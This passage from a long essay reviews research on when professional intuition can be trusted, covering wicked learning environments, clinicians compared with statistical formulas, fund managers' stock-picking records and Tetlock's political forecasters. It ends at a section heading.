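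Using a formal model, Einhorn and Hogarth found that people could acquire and keep unjustified confidence under a wide range of conditions, without being unusually stupid or vain. The model doesn't measure how many real workplaces meet those conditions. Einhorn later named such tasks outcome-irrelevant learning structures. When people misunderstand how such a task works, good outcomes may not correct their bad judgment and may even make it worse.

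### Recognising a wicked environment in advance

If researchers called an environment wicked only after its experts had been wrong, the term would not explain the experts' errors. In his 2001 book, Hogarth proposed questions that people can ask before they trust an intuition. These include how often the person has made this type of judgment, whether they know their own track record, how clear and immediate the feedback was, whether self-fulfilling prophecies could have biased it, and how much luck was involved.

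Some of these questions are easy to answer without knowing how accurate anyone is. We can see from a firm's hiring procedure that the results for rejected applicants are missing and that mentors may affect the results for those hired. We can also predict the direction of some errors. The shop example implies that people will underestimate demand, and they did in the experiments that Larrick and Feiler report.

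Other mismatches are much harder to see in advance. Case D arises because the manager doesn't know that the applicants have changed, so asking the manager won't help. Whether there is a mismatch also depends on which past cases the manager treats as relevant. Past applicants for sales jobs may be a good guide to new ones but a poor guide to applicants for management jobs, and Hogarth and colleagues acknowledge that different choices can lead to different conclusions. Their scheme classifies environments, so it can help us find where problems may arise, but it doesn't measure how wicked each environment is.

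People can come to believe that two unrelated things are related because they are in a wicked environment, where they see only a filtered set of cases. They can also make this mistake after seeing a fair set of cases, if they interpret it in light of what they already believed, so the error alone doesn't show that the environment is wicked.

### Correcting for what is missing

People may not correct for missing cases even when they are told how the cases went missing. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested this by paying participants to estimate the average of six numbers. A computer drew the numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, with repeats allowed. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if needed to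 reach a minimum of three.

Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could begin. Suppose someone sees 130, guesses high and then sees 110, 150 and 70. The four visible numbers average 115. The two missing numbers must both be below 100, and each has an expected value of 70. Including them lowers the estimate to 100.

Many people left out this step. Enke compared the group with hidden numbers to a control group who also saw a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden number, so both groups had the same information. The group with hidden numbers gave estimates that were biased towards their initial guesses. Among participants who followed a stable rule, 87 per cent made either the full correction or none.

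Further versions of the experiment suggest that the hidden numbers often did not come to mind. In two of them, any hidden number had to be 70 if the participant had guessed high, so correcting for the hidden numbers was equally easy whatever the visible ones were. People still ignored the hidden numbers more often when the visible ones were hard to average, such as 104, 128 and 136, even though they spent longer on the problem. A simple reminder to consider the numbers they could not see roughly halved the neglect.

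*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game in which people learned from others' outcomes. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. A likely reason is that sophisticated investors avoid more of the bad projects, so the outcomes others see are even further above average.

People can therefore correct for missing data to some extent, especially when reminded. But Enke's participants had a much easier task than most professionals, because they knew the selection rule and the possible values of every hidden number. A hiring manager who remembers the 900 rejected applicants still doesn't know whether 100 or 800 of them would have succeeded. Hogarth and colleagues note that it is unclear, even in principle, how someone should correct for missing observations.

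Collecting the missing observations can also be expensive. The waiter may know that his service affects his tips and still decide against the experiment, because it will cost him money if his predictions are right. Einhorn and Hogarth see this as a conflict between acting well now and learning to act better later, and they doubt that awareness of the problem would lead people to choose learning.

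### Whether messy domains have to be wicked

Many professionals work in what educational researchers call ill-structured domains, where cases with the same name can look very different. Two heart attacks may produce different symptoms, and two companies may have a competitive advantage for unrelated reasons. Commoncog argues that such domains are not necessarily wicked. Someone in an ill-structured domain may be able to follow the results of their decisions for years, and it is possible to work in an orderly one without receiving any feedback.

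A messy domain makes it harder to establish that the setting where a judge learned matches the one where they now have to judge, because they have fewer comparable cases and may not know which differences matter. Variety in past cases can make such an environment kinder. For example, a doctor who has seen many varied heart attacks is in a much better position than one who has seen only textbook examples.

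Commoncog's argument is less convincing about investing. The essay suggests that investors can make stock picking less wicked by recording their decisions and studying past cases. These habits may give them more accurate feedback, but Kahneman and Klein object that share prices are unpredictable from public information, and better feedback would not change that. Larrick and Feiler show that predictability can also depend on the task. An analyst can learn to estimate what a company's shares are worth by comparing its earnings with those of other companies, but has far less chance of learning to predict how the price will change.

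## Clinicians compared with statistical formulas

Clinical psychology and medicine are good fields for testing professional intuition, because experts often predict who will recover, relapse or reoffend, and someone eventually records what happened. Researchers can compare these predictions with those of a formula that uses the same facts. If the formula does better, the clinician missed something they could have learned from those facts.

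### Meehl's question

In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl asked how someone should combine a set of facts about a person into a prediction. People in every profession use clinical judgment, which means combining the facts in their heads. Actuarial judgment uses a fixed rule, such as an equation or a table, based on recorded relations between cues and outcomes. Both methods can use the same types of information. A psychologist who forms an impression from test scores is making a clinical judgment, while an equation can include a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn.

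*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes an early comparison. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois and counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, were in each offender's favour. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted how the offenders would do on parole. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every offender.

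Clinicians and the formula should predict the same cases, because a clinician who can skip the hard ones has an unfair advantage. They should also have the same information. Researchers often give the clinicians extra facts, but that favours the clinicians, so it cannot explain why a formula does better. Finally, the formula has to predict new cases. An equation fitted to 100 patients will partly reflect chance patterns in that group, so its accuracy with them will exaggerate how well it would do with the next 100.

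Researchers had made about 20 comparisons of clinicians with statistical formulas by 1954, and Grove and Meehl report that the formula did at least as well in every one. In one comparison, college counsellors predicted first-year students' grades after interviewing each student and reading an eight-page form and the results of several tests. An equation that used only school grades and an aptitude test score did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

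In another comparison, a 30-item scale predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale put about 81 per cent of 343 patients in the correct category out of five, while the psychiatrists got about 45 per cent right. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions, so the scale's advantage probably came from how it combined the items.

### Twenty-nine judges and 861 test profiles

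Meehl then chose a task that should have suited clinicians. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a questionnaire that gives each patient a profile of scores on several scales. Psychologists believed that the pattern of scores mattered more than the individual scores, so simply adding the scores would be a poor way to read a profile. Meehl collected the profiles of 861 patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Staff had diagnosed slightly under half as psychotic and the rest as neurotic, a term then used for conditions such as anxiety in which patients stay in touch with reality. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists with varying amounts of experience tried to infer each patient's diagnosis from the profile.

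Lewis Goldberg compared clinicians with a rule that adds three of a patient's test scores and subtracts two others. The rule classifies the patient as psychotic if the result is 45 or more, and as neurotic otherwise. The clinicians were right in 62 per cent of cases on average and the best clinician in 67 per cent, while the rule was right in 70 per cent. Calling every patient neurotic would have been right in 53 per cent, so the average clinician improved on that by only about half as much as the rule did.

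The correct answers were diagnoses made by staff who, in some samples, may have been influenced by the profile. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) lists three of the seven samples as free of this influence. The typical judge's correlation with the diagnosis averaged 0.17 in those three samples and 0.33 in the other four, while the rule's averaged 0.39 and 0.45. Some of the judges' apparent accuracy may therefore have been agreement with staff who had read the same profiles in the same way.

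Goldberg also built a linear model of each judge, using the judge's answers and no information about the true diagnoses. Twenty-five of the 29 models predicted the diagnoses better than the judges they imitated. The models usually did better even on cases that were not used to build them. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, it beat the judge in 72 per cent of comparisons.

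However, the improvement was small. The typical judge's correlation with the diagnosis was 0.28 and the typical model's was 0.31, compared with 0.46 for the best linear rule. The lens model equation helps to explain why. The judges' average consistency was 0.77, and perfect consistency would have raised the equation's first term from 0.24 to 0.31. But a linear model also loses the roughly 0.05 that the judge gained from non-linear patterns. Most of the gap between the judges and the best rule remained after modelling, because the judges had given the scales the wrong weights.

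Averaging the answers of all 29 judges worked better than modelling a typical judge, with a correlation of 0.35. Averaging takes a lot of work because every judge has to assess every patient.

### Practice with immediate answers

To test whether more practice and better feedback would help, Leonard Rorer and Goldberg had judges make 4,000 practice judgments on MMPI profiles, with the correct diagnosis available immediately after each one. None matched the rule's 70 per cent accuracy. Some then received the rule's answer for each profile and could use it as they wished. They generally improved a little, but each would have done better by following the rule every time.

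The training was a kind environment because judges learned every patient's diagnosis, whatever they had predicted, and their predictions could not affect it. Missing or misleading feedback therefore cannot explain why they fell short. More likely, they fell short because the task was noisy and had many cues. Good feedback can prevent a judge from learning false lessons, but judges still learn slowly from it how much weight to give each of 11 scores.

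Doctors who do worse than a formula can still learn, and some have improved quickly when told what to look for. The psychiatrist Daniel Luchins describes an example in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge* (2012). Family practice residents at one hospital were sending 90 per cent of patients with suspected heart attacks to the coronary care unit, including many who did not need it. The researchers Green and Mehr planned to give them a card with a formula that used seven findings from the patient's history and heart tracing. The residents' decisions improved after they heard about the cards but before they received them, and stayed better after the researchers took the cards away. They were about as accurate as the formula could have been. They had apparently learned which cues mattered without learning the mathematics, much as people in laboratory experiments benefit from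 information about the task.

Ordinary professional experience seems to help much less. In 1984 Leli and Filskov asked clinicians to identify progressive brain damage from intelligence test results. A statistical rule correctly classified 83 per cent of new cases, compared with 63 per cent for inexperienced clinicians and 58 per cent for experienced ones. When the researchers gave clinicians the rule's results, both groups improved, but neither reached 83 per cent.

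The wider evidence suggests that experience has a small benefit. Spengler, White and colleagues (2009), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, combined studies from 1970 to 1996 and found that clinicians with more experience or education were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen clinician from the more experienced group would be more accurate than one from the less experienced group about 53 per cent of the time. An update covering 6,685 clinicians in research from 1997 to 2010 found a similar effect of 0.16 standard deviations, or about 54.5 per cent on the same measure.

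### Why crude formulas work

Experts can contribute useful observations even when their overall judgments are poor. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated both particular features of each slide and the overall severity of the disease. Their severity ratings failed to predict survival, but a statistical formula based on their feature ratings did predict it. The pathologists had seen useful information but failed to use it in their overall ratings. However, judging how severe a disease looks is not quite the same as forecasting survival.

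In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argues that this is a general pattern: experts are good at choosing and coding cues but bad at combining them. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested how carefully the cues have to be combined. They put the cues on a common scale, made sure each counted in the right direction, and chose the weights at random, repeating this 10,000 times for each task. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the average correlations between the predictions and the outcome.

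| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Statistically fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

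Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges in the first two tasks and better in the others. The judges may therefore have known little more than which cues to use and in which direction. A model's win over a judge, as in Goldberg's result, doesn't establish that the judge had a good policy and applied it inconsistently.

Changing the weights usually makes little difference because the resulting scores remain closely related. Suppose two cues, X and Y, are uncorrelated, and one person gives X twice the weight of Y while another does the reverse. Their scores will still have a correlation of 0.80. If the cues are positively correlated, as aptitude scores and grades usually are, the scores will correlate even more strongly.

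The accuracy of equal weights also has a simple formula when the cues are on a common scale:

accuracy = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / √(m + m(m − 1)r̄)

Here m is the number of cues, each r is one cue's correlation with the outcome, and r̄ is the average correlation between the cues. If three unrelated cues each have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, their sum has a correlation of 0.52 with it. If the cues also have correlations of 0.3 with each other, they partly repeat the same information, and the sum's correlation with the outcome falls to 0.41. In both cases, the sum predicts the outcome better than any single cue. The same arithmetic explains why the average of Goldberg's 29 judges did better than a typical judge.

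Fitted weights should in principle predict better than equal ones, but researchers have to estimate them from a limited number of cases. According to Dawes, researchers need 15 or 20 cases per cue before fitted weights do better than equal ones on new cases. In the Oregon example, the formula's three cues were a test score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college. With equal weights, the formula's scores had a correlation of 0.48 with faculty ratings several years later. The correlation for the admissions committee's judgments was 0.19, although that comparison used only 23 students.

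An even cruder formula predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Among 30 couples who described themselves as happily married, only two argued more often than they had sex. All 12 unhappy couples did. The formula still depended on a person to choose which two things to count.

### The record across many studies

Grove and Meehl summarise a meta-analysis of 136 studies. Grove and other colleagues published the full analysis in 2000. The predictions ranged from medical diagnoses to job performance and bankruptcy. The researchers counted a difference as meaningful if it was about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. By this standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in eight, and the other 64 showed no clear difference. On average, formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate.

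In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reported similar results for mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies from 56 years of research, and in the most rigorous comparisons statistical methods had a 13 per cent advantage in accuracy. The size of the advantage depended on what people were predicting, the type of formula and how much information was available.

Clinicians matched the formula in nearly half of the 136 studies. A hospital may prefer the formula when the two tie, since it is usually cheaper, but the ties also suggest that clinicians have some skill. In most of the studies, though, clinicians had more information than the formula, which probably helped them. The eight studies that clinicians won had no obvious feature in common, so they aren't evidence that clinical judgment is reliably better in any particular specialty.

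Dawes says that the best judges in these studies rarely beat even simple rules. In one study, 43 loan officers had to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities alone classified 80 per cent correctly, and only nine officers did better. However, a bank would have needed to know in advance which ratio to use.

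Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, offers a theoretical explanation for the formulas' success. Meehl's problems have a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and researchers score the predictions only on average. Statistical decision theory favours a statistical rule under those conditions. Much professional work does not meet them, so the 136 studies are weaker evidence about that work.

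### Broken legs

The best-known case for overruling a formula is the broken-leg problem. In Luchins's version, a formula gives a horse a high probability of winning today's race, but someone at the track knows that the horse broke its leg this morning. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the past results. Anyone who knows about the injury should ignore the prediction.

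Clinicians can see an exception like the broken leg where there is none. Suppose a formula is right in 70 of 100 cases and a clinician reverses its answer in ten. If those ten are no different from the rest, the clinician will correct three errors and spoil seven right answers, leaving 66 correct. The clinician improves on the formula only if more than half of the reversals are right. A broken leg meets that standard because its effect on a race is almost certain. An impression that a patient "seems different" may not. The clinicians who received the rule's answers in Rorer and Goldberg's study and in Leli and Filskov's would have done better to reverse fewer of them.

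Clinicians may also notice combinations of cues that a linear formula misses. In Goldberg's data, the judges' non-linear use of the MMPI scores contributed slightly to their accuracy. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, later identified the rules behind this contribution and showed that they helped to predict the diagnosis. The psychologists who believed that the pattern of scores mattered were therefore partly right. But once researchers identify such a rule, they can add it to a formula, which will apply it consistently.

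Another objection is that statistics describe groups, while a doctor has to treat one particular patient. Grove and Meehl reply with a thought experiment. A dictator makes you play Russian roulette and lets you choose between a revolver with one bullet in six chambers and another with five. You would choose the first revolver even though you will fire only one shot. They accept that deciding which group to place a patient in is a real problem, because the same person may fit several groups with different chances of recovery.

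### Prediction and treatment

Luchins's more serious objection is that doctors want to change what happens to their patients. Knowing how long someone is likely to live may be less useful than knowing what is making them ill. Medicine has often advanced by searching for causes, and a doctor who understands how a disease works may be able to reason about a case unlike any in the records. The experiments also present a ready-made choice between a few options. In practice, much of a doctor's skill may lie in recognising that a decision is needed and working out the options.

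Grove and Meehl answer that choosing a treatment is itself a prediction, since the doctor must believe that it will improve the patient's chances. That is true, but the available formula may not make the prediction the doctor needs. A formula based on past patients predicts what will happen under the care those patients received. To choose between two treatments, a doctor needs to know what would happen under each. Einhorn's formula could help identify which patients with Hodgkin's disease would die sooner, but not what would help them live longer. The comparisons are therefore strong evidence about forecasting but much weaker evidence about choosing treatments.

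Counting correct answers can also hide differences that matter to patients. Two doctors may be equally good at telling sick patients from healthy ones but differ in how much evidence they need before diagnosing a disease. The one who needs less evidence will miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that differences between medical rules and clinicians probably come from different thresholds for diagnosis. If so, which method is better for a particular disease depends on how harmful a missed diagnosis is compared with a false alarm.

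### Recent evidence on violence and crime

Courts, prisons and psychiatric hospitals still need to predict who will be violent, and recent research on these predictions supports Meehl's conclusion. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 studies that directly compared such tools with unstructured judgment, covering 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools were better at predicting violent, sexual and general offending. Their advantage held across populations and settings, and remained after accounting for the risk of bias in the studies.

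Some of these tools use structured professional judgment, in which an assessor considers a fixed list of risk factors but makes the final judgment without a formula. In an analysis summarized by Palo Alto University, these tools and actuarial ones did not differ significantly in accuracy. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having to consider the same relevant cues in every case, even if a person combines them.

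The tools still make many mistakes. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide is an actuarial tool first developed with male offenders in Ontario. Across more than 60 replications, a randomly chosen person who later reoffended violently had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who did not about 72 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. According to the Palo Alto University summary, only 41 per cent of people classed as high risk by tools for violent offending went on to commit a violent offence. Low-risk classifications were right 91 per cent of the time, which is easier to achieve when most people do not reoffend.

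A tool can be better than a professional's unaided judgment and still not be good enough for its intended use. Ryland, Burghart and colleagues (2025) reviewed tools that predict health and crime outcomes for people in contact with the police in *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage*. Some newer, larger-scale tools performed better, but they concluded that the evidence does not support routine use of most existing tools.

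## Stock picking and long-range political forecasts

The clinicians in Meehl's comparisons missed regularities that a formula could use. Professional investors have a harder task, because a regularity tends to disappear when many of them can see it. Competition doesn't remove political forecasters' cues in this way, but the events they predict can depend on accidents, and they may wait decades to learn whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein write that, to a good approximation, people who predict the value of individual shares or long-term political events work in a "zero-validity" environment, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. The evidence supports this claim better for shares than for politics.

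### Why public cues stop predicting returns

Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, and it announces a contract that makes them worth $60. Anyone who buys at $50 can expect to gain $10, so investors keep buying until the price is close to $60. The contract is still a good sign for the company's profits, but it no longer suggests that the shares will do better than others, because the price has already risen. Economists call a market efficient to the extent that its prices reflect the available information.

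A change in an infant's colour may mean infection, and this sign works just as well when every nurse knows it. But if every investor learns that a certain ratio identifies cheap shares, their purchases will push up the prices of those shares until the ratio stops working. In lens model terms, competition pushes Re towards zero for any public cue. Better investors strengthen this effect because they leave fewer mispriced shares for others to find.

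Prices can't reflect all information, though. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if they did, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would do any, and the information would never reach the prices. A market must therefore leave some reward for research, but it is likely to be small and may not last once rivals notice it.

The main obstacle to learning from investment results is that each one is mostly noise. The feedback is otherwise unusually good. Investors can see every day exactly how each purchase is doing and, unlike hiring managers, can also look up how every share they turned down has performed.

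### How long it takes to recognise skill

Take a manager whose true ability is worth two percentage points a year more than the market, which would be an excellent record. Luck moves the yearly result up or down with a standard deviation of six points. To judge whether such a record could be luck, statisticians divide the average gain by its margin of error, which gives the t-statistic:

t = average gain × √years ÷ yearly variation

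By convention, a t of about 2 counts as good evidence, because a manager with no skill would reach it only about 2 per cent of the time. Here t is 2 × √years ÷ 6, which reaches 2 after 36 years.

| Years of results | Expected t-statistic | Chance that this skilled manager is behind the market |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 37% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 23% |
| 10 | 1.05 | 15% |
| 36 | 2.00 | 2% |

These figures assume that each year's luck is independent and follows a bell curve. Even after 36 years, the manager has only a 50% chance of reaching a t of 2, because 2 is the middle of the range of likely results. Out of 1,000 managers with no skill, about 23 would also reach it.

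Real figures are only a little more encouraging. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) studied 783 professionally managed portfolios, run mostly for institutions such as pension funds. On average, the portfolios beat their benchmarks by 2.6 percentage points a year, and their results varied around the benchmark by about 5.7 points. A manager with exactly those figures would need about 19 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. The study had just over five years of data on the average portfolio.

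Most managers who wait that long will also find that the market has changed. The companies are different, rivals have copied the old methods, and early results may no longer predict later ones well. Such changes can turn an unpredictable task into a wicked environment, as in the hiring example, where the best candidates stop applying without the manager knowing.

### The records of advisers and funds

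*Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes a search for lasting skill among a firm's 25 advisers, who managed money for very wealthy clients. Kahneman had eight years of their yearly scores, which largely determined their bonuses. If some advisers were better than others, those who did well in one year should have tended to do well in another, so he calculated the correlation for each of the 28 possible pairs of years. The average was 0.01. The Skeptic's Dictionary quotes his verdict that the results resembled "a dice-rolling contest, not a game of skill".

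The firm was clearly paying bonuses mostly for luck, but 25 advisers are too few to rule out small differences in skill. If the spread in yearly results was about one point from skill and six from luck, the expected correlation between any two years would be 1² ÷ (1² + 6²), or about 0.03. With 25 advisers, chance alone could easily move the average correlation by 0.04, so Kahneman could not have told 0.03 from zero. A skill spread of two points would give a correlation of 0.10, which fits his result much less well. The correlation measures only differences between advisers, so it would be close to zero if all 25 were equally good.

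Much larger records exist for investment funds. S&P Dow Jones Indices publishes a scorecard, SPIVA, that compares active funds, whose managers choose what to buy, with an index of the whole market or part of it. The company earns money from its indices, so it has an interest in the result, but anyone can inspect its method. *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67 per cent of active funds that invest in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 index in the first half of 2026, as did 79 per cent in 2025. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) reports that there were only three years out of 25 in which most such funds beat the index. Results are worse over long periods. *Active Management's Persistent Failure* (Swedroe) reports that 95 per cent of all domestic American share funds fell behind their benchmark over the 20 years to 2025.

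Some markets seem easier to beat. In the first half of 2026, only 38 per cent of emerging-market funds trailed their index, and Ganti and colleagues suggest that conditions that year favoured funds investing abroad. Six months of results are weak evidence that the managers of emerging-market funds knew more.

Fees explain only part of the failure. A fund that matches the index before fees will trail it afterwards, but Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty found in *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* that 67 per cent of institutional accounts invested in large companies did worse than the S&P 500 in 2025 even before fees.

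SPIVA's headline figures also give small and large funds the same weight. *Active U.S. Funds Not Quite So Bad?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes work by Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley, who argue that the scorecard understates how well active funds do and look at the share of money instead of the share of funds. In one category of large-company funds, Ganti reports an average return of 14.3 per cent in 2025 when every fund counts equally and 19.7 per cent when larger funds count for more. Investors as a group therefore did better than the count of failing funds suggests.

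Checking whether the same funds keep winning is a better test of skill than counting how many win in one year. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* (Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues) followed 334 large-company funds that were in the top half of their category in 2021. In each of the next four years, 4.5 per cent stayed in the top half, fewer than the 6.25 per cent expected if every year were a coin toss. But of the funds in the top half in 2023, 49 per cent stayed there for the next two years, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

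Over longer periods, that second result no longer looks like skill. Of the large-company funds that ranked in the bottom quarter for 2020–2022, 49 per cent ranked in the top quarter over the next three years. Only 6 per cent of the funds in the top quarter stayed there. Luck alone would not produce such a reversal either. A likely reason is that many funds favour the same type of share, such as fast-growing technology companies, and rise and fall together as that type becomes more or less popular. An investor who used the first three years to decide which managers to trust would have drawn almost exactly the wrong conclusion.

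In a 2010 study of American share funds, Eugene Fama and Kenneth French tried to separate luck from skill. They simulated thousands of histories in which no manager had any skill but the funds' results varied as much as they had in reality, and compared the best and worst simulated records with the real ones. After costs, few real funds did well enough to suggest that their managers had enough skill to cover those costs. When Fama and French added fees back, the best and worst real records were more extreme than luck would produce, so some managers did seem to be truly better than the market and others worse. An outsider would still have trouble identifying the skilled managers from returns alone.

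### Where investors get misleading feedback

Failed funds tend to close, so studying only the funds that remain introduces survivorship bias. Of the active funds that were buying fast-growing large American companies 20 years ago, 66 per cent have closed and fewer than 1 per cent survived and beat comparable index funds, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026* (2026). Ganti and colleagues found that 23 per cent of the worst-performing quarter of American share funds closed or merged within the next five years, compared with 10 per cent of the best quarter.

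SPIVA avoids this bias by starting with every fund that existed at the beginning of the period and counting those that disappeared as failures. Ganti reports that closed funds accounted for most of the 20-year shortfall in one large fund category. The scorecard may slightly overstate failure, since a fund can close for reasons unrelated to its returns.

Rising markets can mislead an investor too. An investor whose shares gain 8 per cent while the market gains 10 has made money, but would have done better by buying the whole market. During a long rise in prices, almost any method of choosing shares will seem to work unless its returns are compared with a benchmark. This is a wicked feature of an otherwise informative environment, but investors can easily correct for it because the benchmark is public.

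### Skilled buying and poor selling

Managers may need decades to learn from their yearly returns, but they make thousands of separate trades. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues studied 2.4 million purchases and 2 million sales between 2000 and 2016. They compared each purchase with buying more of a random share the manager already owned, and each sale with selling a random share instead. Pooling the trades let them find patterns that would be invisible in one manager's record.

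Over the following year, the shares the managers bought did nearly 1.2 percentage points better than the random alternative. But the shares they sold also did 0.8 points better than randomly chosen sales, so the managers would have done better to pick what to sell at random.

The managers' own trades could have distorted these figures, since a large purchase can push up a share's price. When the researchers ignored the first week after each trade, the advantage from buying fell to about 0.9 points, while the loss from selling rose to 0.9. Both results held in many other checks, including comparisons with shares of similar size and risk.

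Akepanidtaworn and colleagues attribute the gap to attention. Managers told them they focused on finding the next good purchase and treated selling mainly as a way to raise cash. Consistent with this, the managers were over 50 per cent more likely to sell shares with the best or worst recent returns than those with middling returns, as if they considered only the shares that stood out. They showed no such tendency when buying. Much of the loss came from selling small holdings that they had never built up.

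The researchers also looked at days when a company announced its earnings, which gives managers a reason to think about a share they already own. Sales on those days did over 1.5 points better than sales on other days, and better than random selling. This suggests the managers could sell well when they paid attention. An announcement also brings new information, so attention may not be the only difference between these sales and sales to raise cash. But purchases did not improve on the same days, which is easier to explain if managers were already paying attention to what they bought.

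The researchers suggest that this costly habit persists partly because the reports that managers and clients usually receive show bad purchases much more clearly than bad sales. A share that a manager buys stays in the portfolio, where its losses are hard to miss, while a share that the manager sells drops out of the reports. One manager described deleting each company from his research list after selling its shares. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test whether managers would sell better if they received better reports.

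These managers thus faced an unpredictable task and also lacked feedback they could easily have had. Their returns were too noisy to show much about their overall skill, and no report could change that. But they could have discovered what was going wrong with their sales by tracking the prices of the shares they sold.

The purchases also count against the strongest version of Kahneman and Klein's claim, because nobody could consistently buy better than at random if shares were completely unpredictable. But Kahneman and Klein were writing about public information, and most of these managers built their own valuations and talked to the companies' executives. Clients tend to hire managers with strong past returns, so the managers in the sample are probably better than the average for their profession.

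### Skill that never reaches the client

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen argue that returns are the wrong measure of a manager's skill. Suppose a manager has ideas that can earn $10 million a year more than the market and charges a fee of 1 per cent. With $200 million to invest, the fund beats the market by 5 per cent before fees and 4 per cent after. Investors notice and send more money. The manager can't find five times as many good ideas, so when the fund reaches $1 billion it beats the market by only 1 per cent before fees, and the fee equals that whole gain. The clients now earn what they would from an index, although the manager is as skilled as before.

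In a 2015 study, Berk and van Binsbergen measured fund managers' skill in dollars by multiplying each fund's return above its benchmark before fees by the size of the fund. They estimated that the average fund gained about $3.2 million a year from the market, and that differences between managers lasted as long as ten years. Better managers ran larger funds and collected more in fees.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who infers from the SPIVA figures that no manager has skill. It also means that feedback can mislead a skilled manager, because returns fall as the fund grows and the manager could mistake this for a loss of ability. But the argument is little help to clients, who still have no reason to expect a higher return than an index fund's. It also doesn't explain why so many funds trail the index before fees.

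### Tetlock's political experts

Political experts rarely get a daily score. They often make predictions too vague to be proved wrong, and can later say that they were almost right or that the event is merely late. Open Philanthropy's review of old forecasts, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, includes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow by 55 per cent between 1975 and 2000, to 6.35 billion. The population grew by about 50 per cent. Whether the forecast counts as correct depends on how close it had to be, which nobody had agreed beforehand.

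The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried to remove this ambiguity. For the study in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he recruited 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and collected about 82,000 forecasts from them over almost 20 years. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that the experts usually rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining at the next election. Most questions were about events one to five years ahead, and the experts answered questions both inside and outside their own subject.

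Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with simple rules, such as predicting that each outcome would happen as often as it had in the past. The experts had trouble beating this rule on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic figures, and formal statistical models did clearly better than the experts. Specialists were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields who answered the same questions.

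Newspapers often reported that the experts had done no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) rejects this summary. The original study did not show that expert forecasts were worthless, and it provided almost no evidence about forecasts more than five years ahead.

The experts' way of thinking affected their accuracy more than their field or their politics did. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many small ones. Hedgehogs tried to explain events with a single theory, while foxes combined several ideas and doubted all of them. Foxes were more accurate, and the probabilities they gave were closer to how often events happened. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts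 in their own speciality, where they knew enough to build a convincing story for almost any prediction.

Extreme forecasts help explain the gap. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event never happens, a forecaster who gave it a 60 per cent chance scores 0.36, while one who gave it 90 per cent scores 0.81. A few mistakes can therefore greatly worsen a confident theorist's score, even if the theory is sometimes right.

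### Forecasts over 10 and 25 years

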